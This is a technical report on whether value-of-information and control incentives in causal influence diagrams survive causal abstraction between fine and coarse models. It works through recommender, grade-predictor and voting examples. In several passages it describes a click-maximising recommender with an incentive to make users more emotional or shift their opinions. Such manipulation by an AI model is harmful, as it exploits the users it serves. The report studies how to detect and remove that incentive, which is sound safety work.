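# Whether value-of-information and control incentives survive causal abstraction between models

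## What an incentive is in a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the decision an agent makes, the utility it maximises and the other variables in its environment, and its arrows stand for cause and effect. Researchers use these diagrams to work out an agent's incentives, meaning which variables the agent would benefit from observing before it decides and which it would benefit from influencing. They don't need to know how the agent works internally, only to assume that it is competent enough to do what serves its objective.

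The incentives a diagram allows for depend on which variables the modeller chooses. For example, a recommender system might pick posts for a social media user and earn reward for clicks. One modeller draws "user opinion" as a single node, with posts affecting opinion and opinion affecting clicks. Another splits that node into the user's political stance and the strength of the user's feelings, and finds that only strength of feeling affects clicks. The first diagram allows for an incentive to influence the user's opinion, while the second allows for an incentive to influence strength of feeling but rules out any incentive to influence stance. Both diagrams may be accurate, yet a safety reviewer could get different answers from them about whether the system has an incentive to shift people's politics.

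Causal abstraction theory defines when a coarse model faithfully represents a finer one. This report examines which conclusions about incentives, if any, carry over between two such models, and under what conditions. Answering this requires exact definitions of the models and the incentives.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over background factors that the model does not explain. All the randomness comes from the background factors, and once their values are set, the functions determine everything else. Incentive analysis uses the version in which the background factors are independent of one another.

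An intervention changes one of the functions. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function of the same causes. The other functions stay the same, so the change spreads to the effects of X but not to its causes. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, but transplanting healthy grass into the garden leaves that probability at 0.5.

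SCMs also support counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on the same occasion had something been different. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online (L), which affects test performance (T) both directly and through attendance (A). A_l denotes the attendance that would result from setting L to l. If the lecture was actually offline and l means online, the nested counterfactual T_{A_l} is the test performance that would have resulted from keeping the lecture offline but setting attendance to what it would have been online. This isolates the part of the lecturer's influence that runs through attendance.

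### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph whose nodes are decisions, utilities or ordinary variables. Arrows into a decision, called information links, show what the agent observes before it decides, and the values of those observations make up the decision context. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds functions and probabilities to a CID for everything except the decision.

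The agent's policy supplies the missing function, which maps the decision context, and possibly some private randomness, to a choice. Adding a policy π to a SCIM yields an ordinary SCM with expected utility E_π[U], where U is the sum of the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. The basic incentive definitions cover models with one decision.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) distinguish graphs from models. A model specifies the functions and probabilities, and it either *has* an incentive or lacks it. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model on that graph has it. Showing that a graph does not admit an incentive therefore rules it out for every choice of functions and probabilities. If a graph does admit an incentive, the actual system may still lack it, because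 a function does not depend on one of its inputs or because two effects cancel.

### Value of information

An observation that the agent already has is *material* if removing its information link would lower the best achievable expected utility. Value of information (VoI) extends the idea to variables that the agent cannot yet see. Let V_with be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach when the model contains a link from X to the decision, and V_without the highest when it contains no such link. X has positive VoI if

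V_with > V_without.

X must not lie downstream of the decision, since the agent cannot observe the result of a choice before making it.

The graphical test for VoI uses d-separation, a rule for reading from a causal graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given a set Z of variables whose values the observer already knows. The rule examines the paths between the two variables, which can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information passes through B unless B is in Z. In a collider (A → B ← C), information passes only if B or one of its descendants is in Z. For example, a burglary and an earthquake are independent, but both set off the alarm, so anyone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar. A path is active if information passes at every intermediate node. If no path is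 active, Z d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given Z in every model on the graph.

A graph admits positive VoI for X exactly when an active path joins X to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's observations other than X. Earlier authors had proved that an observation without such a path is useless. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse and applied the test to a system that recommends calorie intake based on the step count from a fitness tracker. The step count is informative because physical activity affects both the count and the ideal diet. An estimate of walking distance computed only from the step count adds nothing, since every path from the estimate to fitness runs through the count, which the system already has as an input. Physical activity also has VoI, although no sensor measures it.

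In a fuller example, a system observes a student's high school and gender and predicts the student's grade. Race affects which high school the student attends, high school affects education, and education affects the grade. The system's utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. The graph admits VoI for high school, which affects accuracy through education and the grade. It also admits VoI for education and for the grade itself. It does not admit VoI for race, because race affects the grade only through high school, which the system observes. Nor does it admit VoI for gender, because gender's only arrow leads into the prediction.

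The graph admits VoI for education, but a particular model on that graph may not have it. The following example is calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published source. Suppose high school and grade are each good or bad with equal probability, education copies high school, and the grade matches education 80% of the time. Without any useful observation, the predictor is right half the time. With high school, it is right 80% of the time, so the VoI of high school is 0.3. Observing the grade as well would raise accuracy to 100%, a further gain of 0.2. Observing education in addition to high school would add nothing, because education copies high school, so this model has no VoI for education.

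### Value of control

Value of control (VoC) measures what the agent would gain if it could also decide how some variable gets its value. X has positive VoC if

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g],

where g is a soft intervention that replaces the function for X, and U_g is the utility that results. The agent picks g and its policy together. The new function may use only the causes that X already has, so the intervention adds no arrows.

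Some directed paths from X to utility run through observations that an optimal agent can ignore, so a directed path alone does not make X worth controlling. An observation is requisite if it passes the VoI test. The minimal reduction of a graph is the graph without the information links from non-requisite observations. A graph admits positive VoC for X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. In the grade predictor, the reduction removes the link from gender to the prediction, so the graph does not admit positive VoC for gender. Race, high school, education and grade all keep a path to accuracy. In the numerical version, an agent that could set every grade to "good" would predict perfectly, so the grade has a VoC of 0.2.

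Controlling a variable can benefit an agent directly or by improving the agent's information. In an introductory post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. He could gain from controlling the weather, which affects the grass directly. He could also gain from controlling the forecast to make it more accurate, although the forecast doesn't affect the grass directly.

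VoC is a weak guide to behaviour because it ignores what the agent can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no means of doing so. VoI has the same limitation, since a pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude even with a broken altimeter. Both concepts describe how much the agent would gain from having extra information or control.

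### Instrumental control incentives

A variable X has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) when the agent's decision can change the agent's utility through X. The definition uses the nested counterfactual from the lecture example, with the decision D in place of L and utility in place of test results. X_d is the value X would take if the decision were d. U_{X_d} is the utility that would follow if the agent acted as its policy prescribes but X took the value X_d. Everitt and colleagues, in the post about Mr Jones, describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it through every other route. If changing the first copy changes utility, X has an ICI.

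In full, a model has an ICI on X if, for every optimal policy π, there is a decision context pa_D of positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

E_π[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π[U | pa_D].

Carey and colleagues write out every quantifier in this version of the definition. The policy comes first, and the context and the alternative decision d may depend on it. Other statements of the definition fix the context in advance and leave the quantifier over d unwritten. Fixing the context first does not change whether there is an incentive, because an agent with one decision can choose separately in each context. If every context offered some optimal choice with no effect through X, those choices would combine into a single optimal policy with no effect through X in any context.

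The order does matter for d. Suppose a recommender posts either sport or politics, the user's interest follows whatever appears, and the user clicks when the post matches that interest. Every policy earns a click every time, so every policy is optimal. If the policy is always to post sport, utility falls from 1 to 0 when the user's interest develops as though the post had been politics (d = politics), because the post no longer matches the interest. If the policy is always to post politics, d = sport has the same effect. Some d changes utility for each optimal policy, so there is an ICI on interest under the definition. No single d does so for all of them, so there would be no ICI if the definition required one.

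*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) keeps the order "for all optimal policies there exists d" but drops the decision context and compares overall averages. This can also change whether an incentive exists. Suppose a calm post earns 10 utility and an inflammatory post earns 0, and an inflamed opinion adds 1 for one type of user and subtracts 1 for another. The two types are equally common, and the recommender can tell them apart. Its only optimal policy is to post calmly to everyone. If we hold the calm post fixed but let opinion develop as though the post had been inflammatory, utility becomes 11 for the first type and 9 for the second. Utility changes in each context but still averages 10, so the incentive disappears when only averages are compared. A coarse model that merges the two types could lose an incentive in the same way, so comparisons between levels of detail should use the version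 with contexts.

The same calculation shows that this recommender has an ICI on opinion even though it never inflames anyone. An ICI means that a channel of influence makes a difference to utility, but it does not establish that the agent uses the channel.

The ICI has the simplest graphical criterion of the three: a graph admits an ICI on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change utility, so the two sides of the definition are equal. For the converse, Carey and colleagues build a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it and everything else is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, and giving X the value it would have had under a choice of 0 lowers utility to 0. Because the proof needs only one such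 model, meeting the criterion does not guarantee that a particular system with that graph has the incentive.

An ICI also depends on more than experiments can reveal. U_{X_d} combines what happens under one decision with what would have happened under another. Carey calls such quantities "cross-world", and in general experiments can't determine them without assumptions that experiments cannot test. For example, suppose a post affects the user's mood, the user's opinion copies the mood, and the user clicks when opinion and mood agree. Consider two models in which each post leaves the user cheerful half the time. In the first, the other post would have produced the same mood, while in the second it would have produced the opposite mood. Every intervention on post, mood or opinion gives the same probabilities in both models. But replacing the user's opinion with the one the other post would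 have produced changes nothing in the first model and prevents every click in the second, so only the second has an ICI on opinion. A map between models that preserves the results of every intervention may therefore still fail to preserve ICIs.

### The recommender

The usual graph of the content recommender has five nodes. The user's original opinions determine a model of those opinions, and the system observes this model before it chooses posts. The posts and original opinions determine the user's influenced opinions. The utility is clicks, which depend on the posts and the influenced opinions. Applying the three criteria by hand to this graph and to the grade predictor gives the following results, where "yes" means the graph admits the incentive.

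| System | Variable | VoI | VoC | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade predictor | Race | no | yes | no |
| Grade predictor | High school | yes | yes | no |
| Grade predictor | Education | yes | yes | no |
| Grade predictor | Grade | yes | yes | no |
| Grade predictor | Gender | no | no | no |
| Grade predictor | Accuracy (utility) | undefined | yes | yes |
| Recommender | Original opinions | yes | yes | no |
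| Recommender | Model of original opinions | yes | yes | no |
| Recommender | Influenced opinions | undefined | yes | yes |
| Recommender | Clicks (utility) | undefined | yes | yes |

Safety researchers worry about the row for influenced opinions. Carey and colleagues note that more emotional users may be easier to predict, so a system that maximises clicks may do better by making its users more emotional. They propose changing the objective to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions then no longer lie on any path to utility, so the ICI on them disappears. The prediction must not take account of the shift in opinion, so they suggest training the model on users who each saw a single post. The analysis also treats the whole recommender as one decision-maker, an assumption open to dispute.

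Even without the ICI, the redesigned system may change opinions as a side effect of showing whatever posts score well. Carey and colleagues also caution that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. An incentive to control the proxy can produce the same decisions. Making a model more granular by splitting one node into several closely related ones can easily create such proxies. In the opening example, a system with an incentive to increase strength of feeling but none to change political stance might do both if the posts that stir people up also polarise them.

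### Information and influence travel differently

VoI concerns what the agent can learn from a variable, while VoC and ICI concern the variable's effects. Rain and wet ground are each evidence of the other, but wetting the ground does not make it rain. The VoI criterion therefore allows paths that run against the causal arrows, and it depends on what the agent already observes. The step count has VoI because a path runs backwards from it to physical activity and then forwards to fitness. It would lose that value if the system could observe physical activity directly. The criteria for VoC and ICI use only directed paths. The agent's observations affect the VoC criterion through the minimal reduction, but they don't affect the ICI criterion.

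Changing a model's level of detail can therefore affect value-of-information and control incentives for different reasons. Merging two observations can remove information the agent relied on, even if every causal effect in the model stays intact. When two variables downstream of the decision are merged, the agent's information does not change, but the merger can combine a variable that does not affect utility with one that lies on a path from the decision to utility.

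### Comparing verdicts between two models

When two models describe the same system, the fine model is the more detailed one and the coarse model is the less detailed one. An incentive verdict is *preserved* if it is the same in both, *created* if it is positive only in the coarse model, and *erased* if it is positive only in the fine model. These terms apply both to the incentives a model has and to the incentives its graph admits, and the verdicts can differ between the two. For example, if the functions in the fine model ignore an arrow, a coarse graph that omits the arrow erases an incentive that the fine graph admits but the fine model does not have.

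A comparison also has to specify which variables correspond. In the recommender with two opinion nodes, posts affect both stance and strength of feeling, but only strength of feeling affects clicks. The coarse graph, with one opinion node, admits an ICI on opinion. This verdict is preserved if opinion is compared with strength of feeling, but created if it is compared with stance. If opinion is compared with the pair as a single object, the verdict is again preserved, because the decision can affect clicks through stance and strength of feeling together. The correspondence has to come from an abstraction map, which links the states and interventions of the fine model to those of the coarse one.

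## The maps that relate a fine causal model to a coarse one

An abstraction map has two parts. The function τ maps each state of the fine model, meaning a value for every variable, to a state of the coarse model. The function ω maps interventions on the fine model to interventions on the coarse one. The coarse model is faithful if intervening in the fine model and then applying τ gives the same result as applying ω to the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. Published definitions differ over what counts as the same result, which interventions the test covers and how freely the modeller may choose ω. They all concern ordinary SCMs, so they apply to a decision problem only once a policy has specified the function for the decision variable.

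### Exact transformations

Sometimes no choice of ω can work. Doctors once treated total cholesterol, the sum of two types called LDL and HDL, as a cause of heart disease, but diets that raised it seemed to increase heart disease in some experiments and reduce it in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) attributes the conflict to a bad abstraction. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on heart disease, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect that a coarse model could predict.

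In their framework, each model comes with a set of allowed hard interventions, which need not include every possible one. Let P_F^i be the probability distribution over fine states under intervention i, and P_C^j the distribution over coarse states under intervention j. Applying τ to every fine state turns P_F^i into a distribution over coarse states, τ(P_F^i). The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if some ω satisfies

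τ(P_F^i) = P_C^{ω(i)} for every allowed fine intervention i.

Two further conditions restrict ω. It must be surjective, so that every allowed coarse intervention can be physically carried out through at least one fine intervention. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its coarse counterpart must equal or extend the other's. For example, suppose X₁ is always 1 and the coarse variable Y is X₁ + X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y equal 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes Y equal 0. Translating these interventions as do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0) gives the correct distributions. But it violates the order condition, because the second fine intervention only adds a step to the first, while do(Y = 0) contradicts do(Y = 1).

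*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the main equation with a vote on a proposition. In the fine model, 99 people each vote for or against, depending on which of two advertisements the campaign runs and on background factors. Another variable counts the votes in favour. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with the number of votes in favour in each of three groups of 33, and the total with a variable for which side won. The only allowed interventions set whether each advertisement runs, and ω leaves them unchanged.

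Suppose the campaign runs only the first advertisement, and 20, 18 and 15 members of the three groups vote in favour. The first route uses the fine model to produce 99 votes and a total of 53, which τ translates into group counts of 20, 18 and 15 and a win. The second route uses the coarse model to produce the three group counts directly and, because they add up to more than 49, a win. The transformation is exact if both routes give each coarse outcome the same probability for every choice of advertisements.

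The example works because it leaves out interventions on individual voters. Forcing one person to vote in favour does not set the group's count to a particular number, so this intervention has no obvious counterpart in the coarse model.

Rubenstein and colleagues proved that several common simplifications are exact. A modeller can drop variables that affect nothing else in the model, or variables that no allowed intervention touches. In a linear model, a group of causes and a group of outcomes can each be replaced by its average if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes and the allowed interventions set a whole group at once. A sequence of exact transformations is also exact, so a modeller can simplify in stages.

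However, dropping a common cause can take a model outside the scope of the standard incentive criteria, even when the transformation is exact. The criteria assume independent background factors, but the dropped variable's effects remain correlated, and the coarse model has to represent this as a correlation between background factors. Rubenstein and colleagues allow such correlations and note that their result on dropping variables would fail without them.

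### Agreement in every background context

An exact transformation compares two models under a single distribution over the background factors, so a convenient choice of distribution can hide large differences between them. Beckers and Halpern give an extreme example with two arbitrary models, say one of the weather and one of an election. In each model, a single setting of the background factors has probability 1, so only one outcome occurs. The only allowed intervention is the empty one, which changes nothing. If τ maps every state of the weather to the one outcome of the election, the equation holds, and the election model is an exact transformation of the weather model. The same construction can make the weather model an exact transformation of the election model.

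They respond by defining a *uniform transformation*, which keeps τ, ω and the functions in both models fixed. For every distribution over the fine model's background factors, some distribution over the coarse model's background factors must make the transformation exact.

The two earlier models of a post, a mood and an opinion give the same probabilities under every intervention, so each is an exact transformation of the other when τ and ω leave everything unchanged. But the transformation is not uniform. In the model where both posts produce the same mood, the user is certain to be cheerful after either post if all the probability is on one particular setting of the background factors. No distribution over the other model's background factors can reproduce this, because any setting that makes the user cheerful after one post makes the user gloomy after the other.

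A setting of all the background factors can be called a background context, to distinguish it from the agent's decision context. Let M_F(u, i) be the state of the fine model in background context u under intervention i, and define M_C in the same way for the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern proved, for countably many allowed interventions, that a transformation is uniform exactly when some function τ_U from fine to coarse background contexts satisfies

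τ(M_F(u, i)) = M_C(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every u and every allowed i.

As in the mood example, the proof puts all the probability on one fine context. Every outcome is then certain, so some single coarse context must reproduce those outcomes under every allowed intervention.

The new definition allows the case of the weather and the election, although Beckers and Halpern say otherwise. Because τ sends every state of the weather to the same election outcome, that outcome is certain under any distribution over the weather, and one election context always reproduces it. Excluding this case requires a restriction on τ itself.

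### Deriving ω from τ

Two more of their examples show what else a uniform transformation permits. In the first, two models share the binary variables X₁ and X₂. In one model, X₂ copies X₁, and the allowed interventions set only X₁. In the other, the variables are independent, and the allowed interventions set both to the same value. The map τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω pairs do(X₁ = x) with do(X₁ = x, X₂ = x). Both interventions always produce the state (x, x), so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet X₁ causes X₂ only in the copying model, and the graphical criteria for control incentives depend on such causal arrows.

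In the second example, the supposedly coarse model contains more detail than the fine one. It has an extra switch variable that affects all the others. The model behaves exactly like the fine one when the switch is 1, but can behave in any way when it is 0. Since τ adds "switch = 1" to every fine state, the comparison never covers what happens at 0.

Beckers and Halpern therefore require τ to be surjective, meaning that every coarse state corresponds to at least one fine state. This excludes the switch, and it also excludes the case of the weather and the election. They deal with the copying model by taking the choice of ω away from the modeller. If x is a setting of some of a model's variables, let Rst(x) be the set of all complete states that agree with x. The derived map ω_τ is then

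ω_τ(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) when τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

To find the coarse counterpart of a fine intervention, we apply τ to every fine state compatible with that intervention. If the results are exactly the states compatible with some coarse intervention, that coarse intervention is the counterpart. At most one can match, and if none does, ω_τ is undefined for the fine intervention. The compatible states include some that violate the model's equations, such as a vote count that doesn't match the votes, because interventions can produce them.

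In the voting example, an intervention that fixes all 33 votes in the first group, 20 of them in favour, has a coarse counterpart, which is to set the group's count to 20. This is because the fine states compatible with the intervention map to exactly the coarse states with that count. Fixing a single vote in favour has no counterpart, because the compatible fine states map to all the coarse states in which the count is at least 1, and no coarse intervention picks out exactly those states. In the copying example, τ leaves every state unchanged, so ω_τ must leave every intervention unchanged, which rules out the misleading pairing.

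A coarse model is a *τ-abstraction* of a fine one if it meets three conditions:

- τ is surjective.
- Some surjective τ_U satisfies the equation for background contexts, with ω_τ in place of ω.
- The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed fine ones.

The modeller still chooses which fine interventions to allow.

### Strong abstraction and dropped variables

*Strong abstraction* removes that choice by testing every fine intervention for which ω_τ is defined. The counterparts of these interventions must include every hard intervention on the coarse model.

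Even sensible simplifications can fail this test. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and the coarse model records only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. With the mass fixed at any positive value, a suitable velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies, so the derived counterpart of setting the mass is the empty intervention. But if velocity, height and mass all start at 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and doubling the mass doubles both. The empty intervention can't reproduce this change because it leaves the coarse model's energies as they were. The coarse model is still a τ-abstraction if the modeller allows only the empty intervention and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

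An abstraction can also fail because some coarse interventions have no fine counterpart. Another of their examples uses a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. One coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. If the upper half is entirely black, the left half contains at least 2,500 black pixels, so no fine intervention can set the first count to 5,000 and leave the second free to take any value.

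Strong abstraction has a consequence for variables that the coarse model leaves out, which follows from the definitions by a short calculation. Let D be a fine variable that τ ignores. Fixing D at some value d leaves all the other variables free, so the compatible states translate into the full set of coarse states. The counterpart of do(D = d) is the empty intervention. Applying the equation for background contexts twice gives

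τ(M_F(u, do(D = d))) = M_C(τ_U(u), ∅) = τ(M_F(u, ∅)),

where ∅ is the empty intervention. Setting D therefore cannot change any coarse variable in any background context. Nor can it do so while another intervention with a counterpart is in force, because adding do(D = d) to that intervention leaves its counterpart the same. Under strong abstraction, a dropped variable may not affect the variables that the coarse model keeps.

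Strong abstraction rules out dropping intermediate causes. Suppose a post determines a user's mood, and the user clicks when cheerful. A modeller drops mood and draws an arrow straight from the post to the click. The resulting coarse model correctly predicts the effect of every post. But making the user gloomy by some other means prevents the click, and the corresponding intervention in the coarse model is to do nothing, so the coarse model misses this effect. It is therefore not a strong abstraction, although it is a τ-abstraction if the modeller leaves interventions on mood out of the allowed set.

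Averages have a similar problem. If a coarse variable is the average of several variables that can each take any real value, fixing one of them still leaves the average free to take any value. The derived counterpart is again the empty intervention, even though fixing that variable generally shifts the average. Group vote counts avoid this problem only because each vote is 0 or 1, so fixing one vote narrows the range of the count and leaves the intervention without a counterpart. Beckers and Halpern state that all the simplifications Rubenstein and colleagues studied satisfy even their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, which includes strong abstraction. Under their own rule for deriving ω, that claim is false for dropped intermediate causes and for averages of real-valued variables unless the allowed interventions are restricted.

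### Constructive abstraction

A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction in which the modeller divides the fine variables into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable, plus a possibly empty cluster of variables to drop. Each coarse variable depends only on its own cluster, so τ breaks up into one function per cluster. The energy example does not qualify, because mass contributes to two coarse variables. The voting model does, once interventions on whole groups and on the result are also allowed. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. They conjectured but did not prove that every strong abstraction is constructive, subject to a few minor technical conditions.

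*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) breaks any map of this kind into three operations. *Marginalisation* drops variables and links their causes directly to their effects. *Variable merge* turns each cluster of variables into one variable whose value is the list of their values. *Value merge* then treats some values of a variable as the same.

They illustrate the operations with a model that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three intermediate variables:

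- Y₁ is x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative.
- Y₂ is x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative.
- Y₃ is x₁ + x₂.

The output Z is half the sum of the intermediate values Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. For inputs of 3 and 1, these values are 2, 0 and 4, so Z is 3. Marginalisation drops Y₃, and Z computes x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs. Variable merge combines Y₁ and Y₂ into a pair. Value merge reduces the pair to a record of which input is larger, and Z outputs that input.

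The first step would not be a strong abstraction, since Y₃ affects the output. With inputs of 3 and 1, setting Y₃ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1, but the coarse counterpart would be to do nothing. Geiger and colleagues avoid the conflict by defining ω only for interventions that fix whole clusters of kept variables. Interventions on dropped variables or on part of a cluster therefore have no counterpart, and the test ignores them. An earlier version of the work, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), instead derived ω by Beckers and Halpern's rule. The published version therefore uses "constructive abstraction" more loosely, allowing a dropped variable to affect the ones that remain.

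Value merge is the riskiest of the three operations. It is safe when the merged values have the same effects on every other variable, whatever else an intervention fixes. If a bird pecks at anything red, a modeller can treat crimson and scarlet as one value without changing any prediction about pecking. In the cholesterol model, combining LDL and HDL into a pair loses nothing, but replacing the pair with its total breaks the condition because it merges values that have different effects on heart disease.

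The last step of the number example also breaks it. Suppose an intervention sets the inputs to 10 and 1 and the pair (Y₁, Y₂) to (2, 0). Before the value merge, the output is half of 2 + 0 + 10 + 1, or 6.5. After the merge, the model retains only the fact that the first input is larger, and the output is 10. The final model gives the right output as long as nobody intervenes on the pair, but it does not meet the definition Geiger and colleagues use. The decomposition into three operations is a result about maps, and each step still has to pass the test for the particular model.

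Merging variables can also create cycles. In a chain A → B → C, merging A with C produces a variable that is both a cause and an effect of B. Geiger and colleagues allow cyclic models, but causal influence diagrams are acyclic, so incentive analysis has to exclude such mergers or treat them separately.

### A reorganisation of the definitions

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose. Their basic unit is the query, a question about a model, such as how its outputs would be distributed if someone set certain variables. An *upward abstraction* maps specific fine interventions, including their values, to coarse ones, as ω does. A *downward abstraction* maps a coarse query that leaves the values open, such as "set the variables in S", to the fine query "set all the clusters that make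 up S".

Lorenz and Tull classify exact transformations as upward abstractions, though they change the original definition slightly by requiring τ to be surjective and no longer requiring ω to preserve order. They show that constructive abstractions are essentially downward abstractions. This requires that, for every set S of coarse variables, setting the corresponding clusters to some values z and then applying τ gives the same result as setting S to τ(z). Every constructive abstraction in this sense also yields an upward one. The condition doesn't cover interventions on dropped variables or on part of a cluster, so their definition constrains dropped variables as little as the one by Geiger and colleagues does.

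They also describe two stricter notions. *Counterfactual abstraction* requires the models to agree on joint questions about what would have happened under several interventions on the same occasion. *Mechanism-level abstraction* requires the models to match on the results of interventions, and also requires each function in the coarse model to correspond to some combination of fine functions. Lorenz and Tull characterise the clusters for which this is possible, but leave open how often such abstractions occur in practice.

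### What each definition guarantees

If a transformation is exact, the two models give the same probabilities for coarse outcomes under each allowed intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues left open whether an exact transformation also preserves counterfactuals. The two mood models show that it need not, because they differ only in their counterfactuals.

Beckers and Halpern's definitions, from uniform transformation onwards, guarantee that the two models agree in every background context, which is enough for counterfactuals as well. In the lecture example, the nested counterfactual T_{A_l} is the test performance with an offline lecture but the attendance that an online lecture would produce. Suppose a fine model records attendance week by week, and the coarse model records only the total. In any background context, putting the lecture online gives weekly figures in the fine model and the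 matching total in the coarse one. If fixing the weekly figures at those values corresponds to fixing the total, both models then give the same test performance. The allowed interventions must include both putting the lecture online and fixing attendance. For the probabilities to match too, the coarse model must take its distribution over background contexts from the fine model through τ_U.

| Definition | Interventions tested | What the models agree on | May a dropped variable affect kept ones? |
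|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | A chosen set, with a chosen ω | Probabilities, for one distribution over background factors | Yes |
| Uniform transformation | A chosen set, with a chosen ω | Outcomes in every background context | Yes |
| τ-abstraction | A chosen set, with ω derived from τ | Outcomes in every background context | Yes, if the set leaves out interventions that would reveal the effect |
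| Strong and constructive abstraction, Beckers and Halpern | Every intervention with a derived counterpart | Outcomes in every background context | No |
| Constructive abstraction, Geiger and colleagues | Every intervention that fixes whole clusters | Outcomes for every setting of the inputs | Yes |
| Constructive abstraction, Lorenz and Tull | Every intervention that fixes whole clusters | Probabilities for every setting of the inputs | Yes |

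The last two rows refer to inputs because Geiger and colleagues work with deterministic models that have no background factors, and Lorenz and Tull let the modeller decide whether to treat background factors as inputs. Constructive abstraction guarantees agreement in every background context if the background factors are inputs, but only matching probabilities if the modeller averages over them. Averaging makes the two mood models identical, although only one of the originals has an ICI on opinion.

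## Extending the maps to models with a free decision and a utility

The definitions of abstraction compare ordinary SCMs, but a SCIM becomes a different SCM under each policy, so a map between two decision problems has to relate two families of SCMs. The map also has to preserve something about utility, because VoI depends on expected utilities and the definitions allow τ to merge or relabel utility values as freely as any others.

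A modeller can still use the existing definitions by filling in a default policy and treating every other policy as an intervention that replaces it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the policy its own node in the graph, which is most useful when several agents respond to one another. With one agent, a default policy is enough as long as the map covers the right interventions.

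### Policies as soft interventions

The hard intervention do(D = d) corresponds to a policy of choosing d whatever the agent observes. A policy that responds to observations is a soft intervention, because it replaces the decision's function with another function of the same causes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives policies and soft interventions the same mathematical form.

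Two models can give utility the same distribution under every hard intervention on the decision and still differ under policies that respond to X. The following example is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published source. Let X be a fair bit, and let the agent bet on 0 or 1. In the first model, utility is 1 if the bet matches X and 0 otherwise. In the second, utility is 1 if the bet matches another fair bit, independent of X, and 0 otherwise. Either bet wins half the time in both models, so do(D = 0) and do(D = 1) give utility the same distribution in each. But an agent that sees X and bets on it always wins in the first model and wins half the time in the second. The VoI of X is therefore 0.5 in the first model and 0 in the second.

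Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) explains how to calculate the effect of a policy that responds to an observation. For a policy that chooses g(x) on seeing X = x, the calculation averages over the values of X:

E[U | do(D = g(X))] = Σ P(x) · E[U | do(D = g(x)), X = x], summed over x.

Each term is the expected utility of one choice at one value of X. For each fixed choice, the two betting models have the same average but not the same individual terms.

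Comparing the models under hard interventions is therefore enough if the comparison covers X and utility jointly. If a map leaves X, the decision, the utility and the agent's other observations unchanged, and the models agree on the joint distribution of these variables under every do(D = d), then every term in the sum is the same in both models, and so is the VoI of X. This argument no longer applies when the coarse model changes one of these variables by merging observations, leaving out options or regrouping payoffs.

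Soft interventions cannot add arrows, so a comparison of VoI has to start from a graph that already contains the link from X to the decision. That graph is enough to define VoI, because V_with is the best expected utility over all policies and V_without is the best over the policies that ignore X. The default policy may also ignore X.

### Abstraction with soft interventions

*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends τ-abstraction to soft interventions, which replace functions. Beckers and Halpern find the coarse counterpart of a hard intervention by translating all the fine states compatible with it. For a soft intervention, Massidda and colleagues count a state as compatible if the new function could produce the state's values for the variables the intervention sets. But different functions can produce the same range of values, so this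 method no longer determines a single counterpart.

Requiring the models to agree in every background context does not solve the problem. In one of their examples, the fine model contains two integers that are never both odd, and the coarse model records only whether each is even. An intervention sets a third variable to the sum of the two integers. In the coarse model, this intervention could make the third variable even exactly when the two integers have the same parity, or exactly when both are even. These rules differ only when both integers are odd, which never happens.

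In a decision problem, the same ambiguity arises between two policies that differ only in how they respond to an observation that never occurs. Both policies have the same expected utility, so the ambiguity cannot change VoI. It could change VoC, because an agent that also controls X might make that observation occur.

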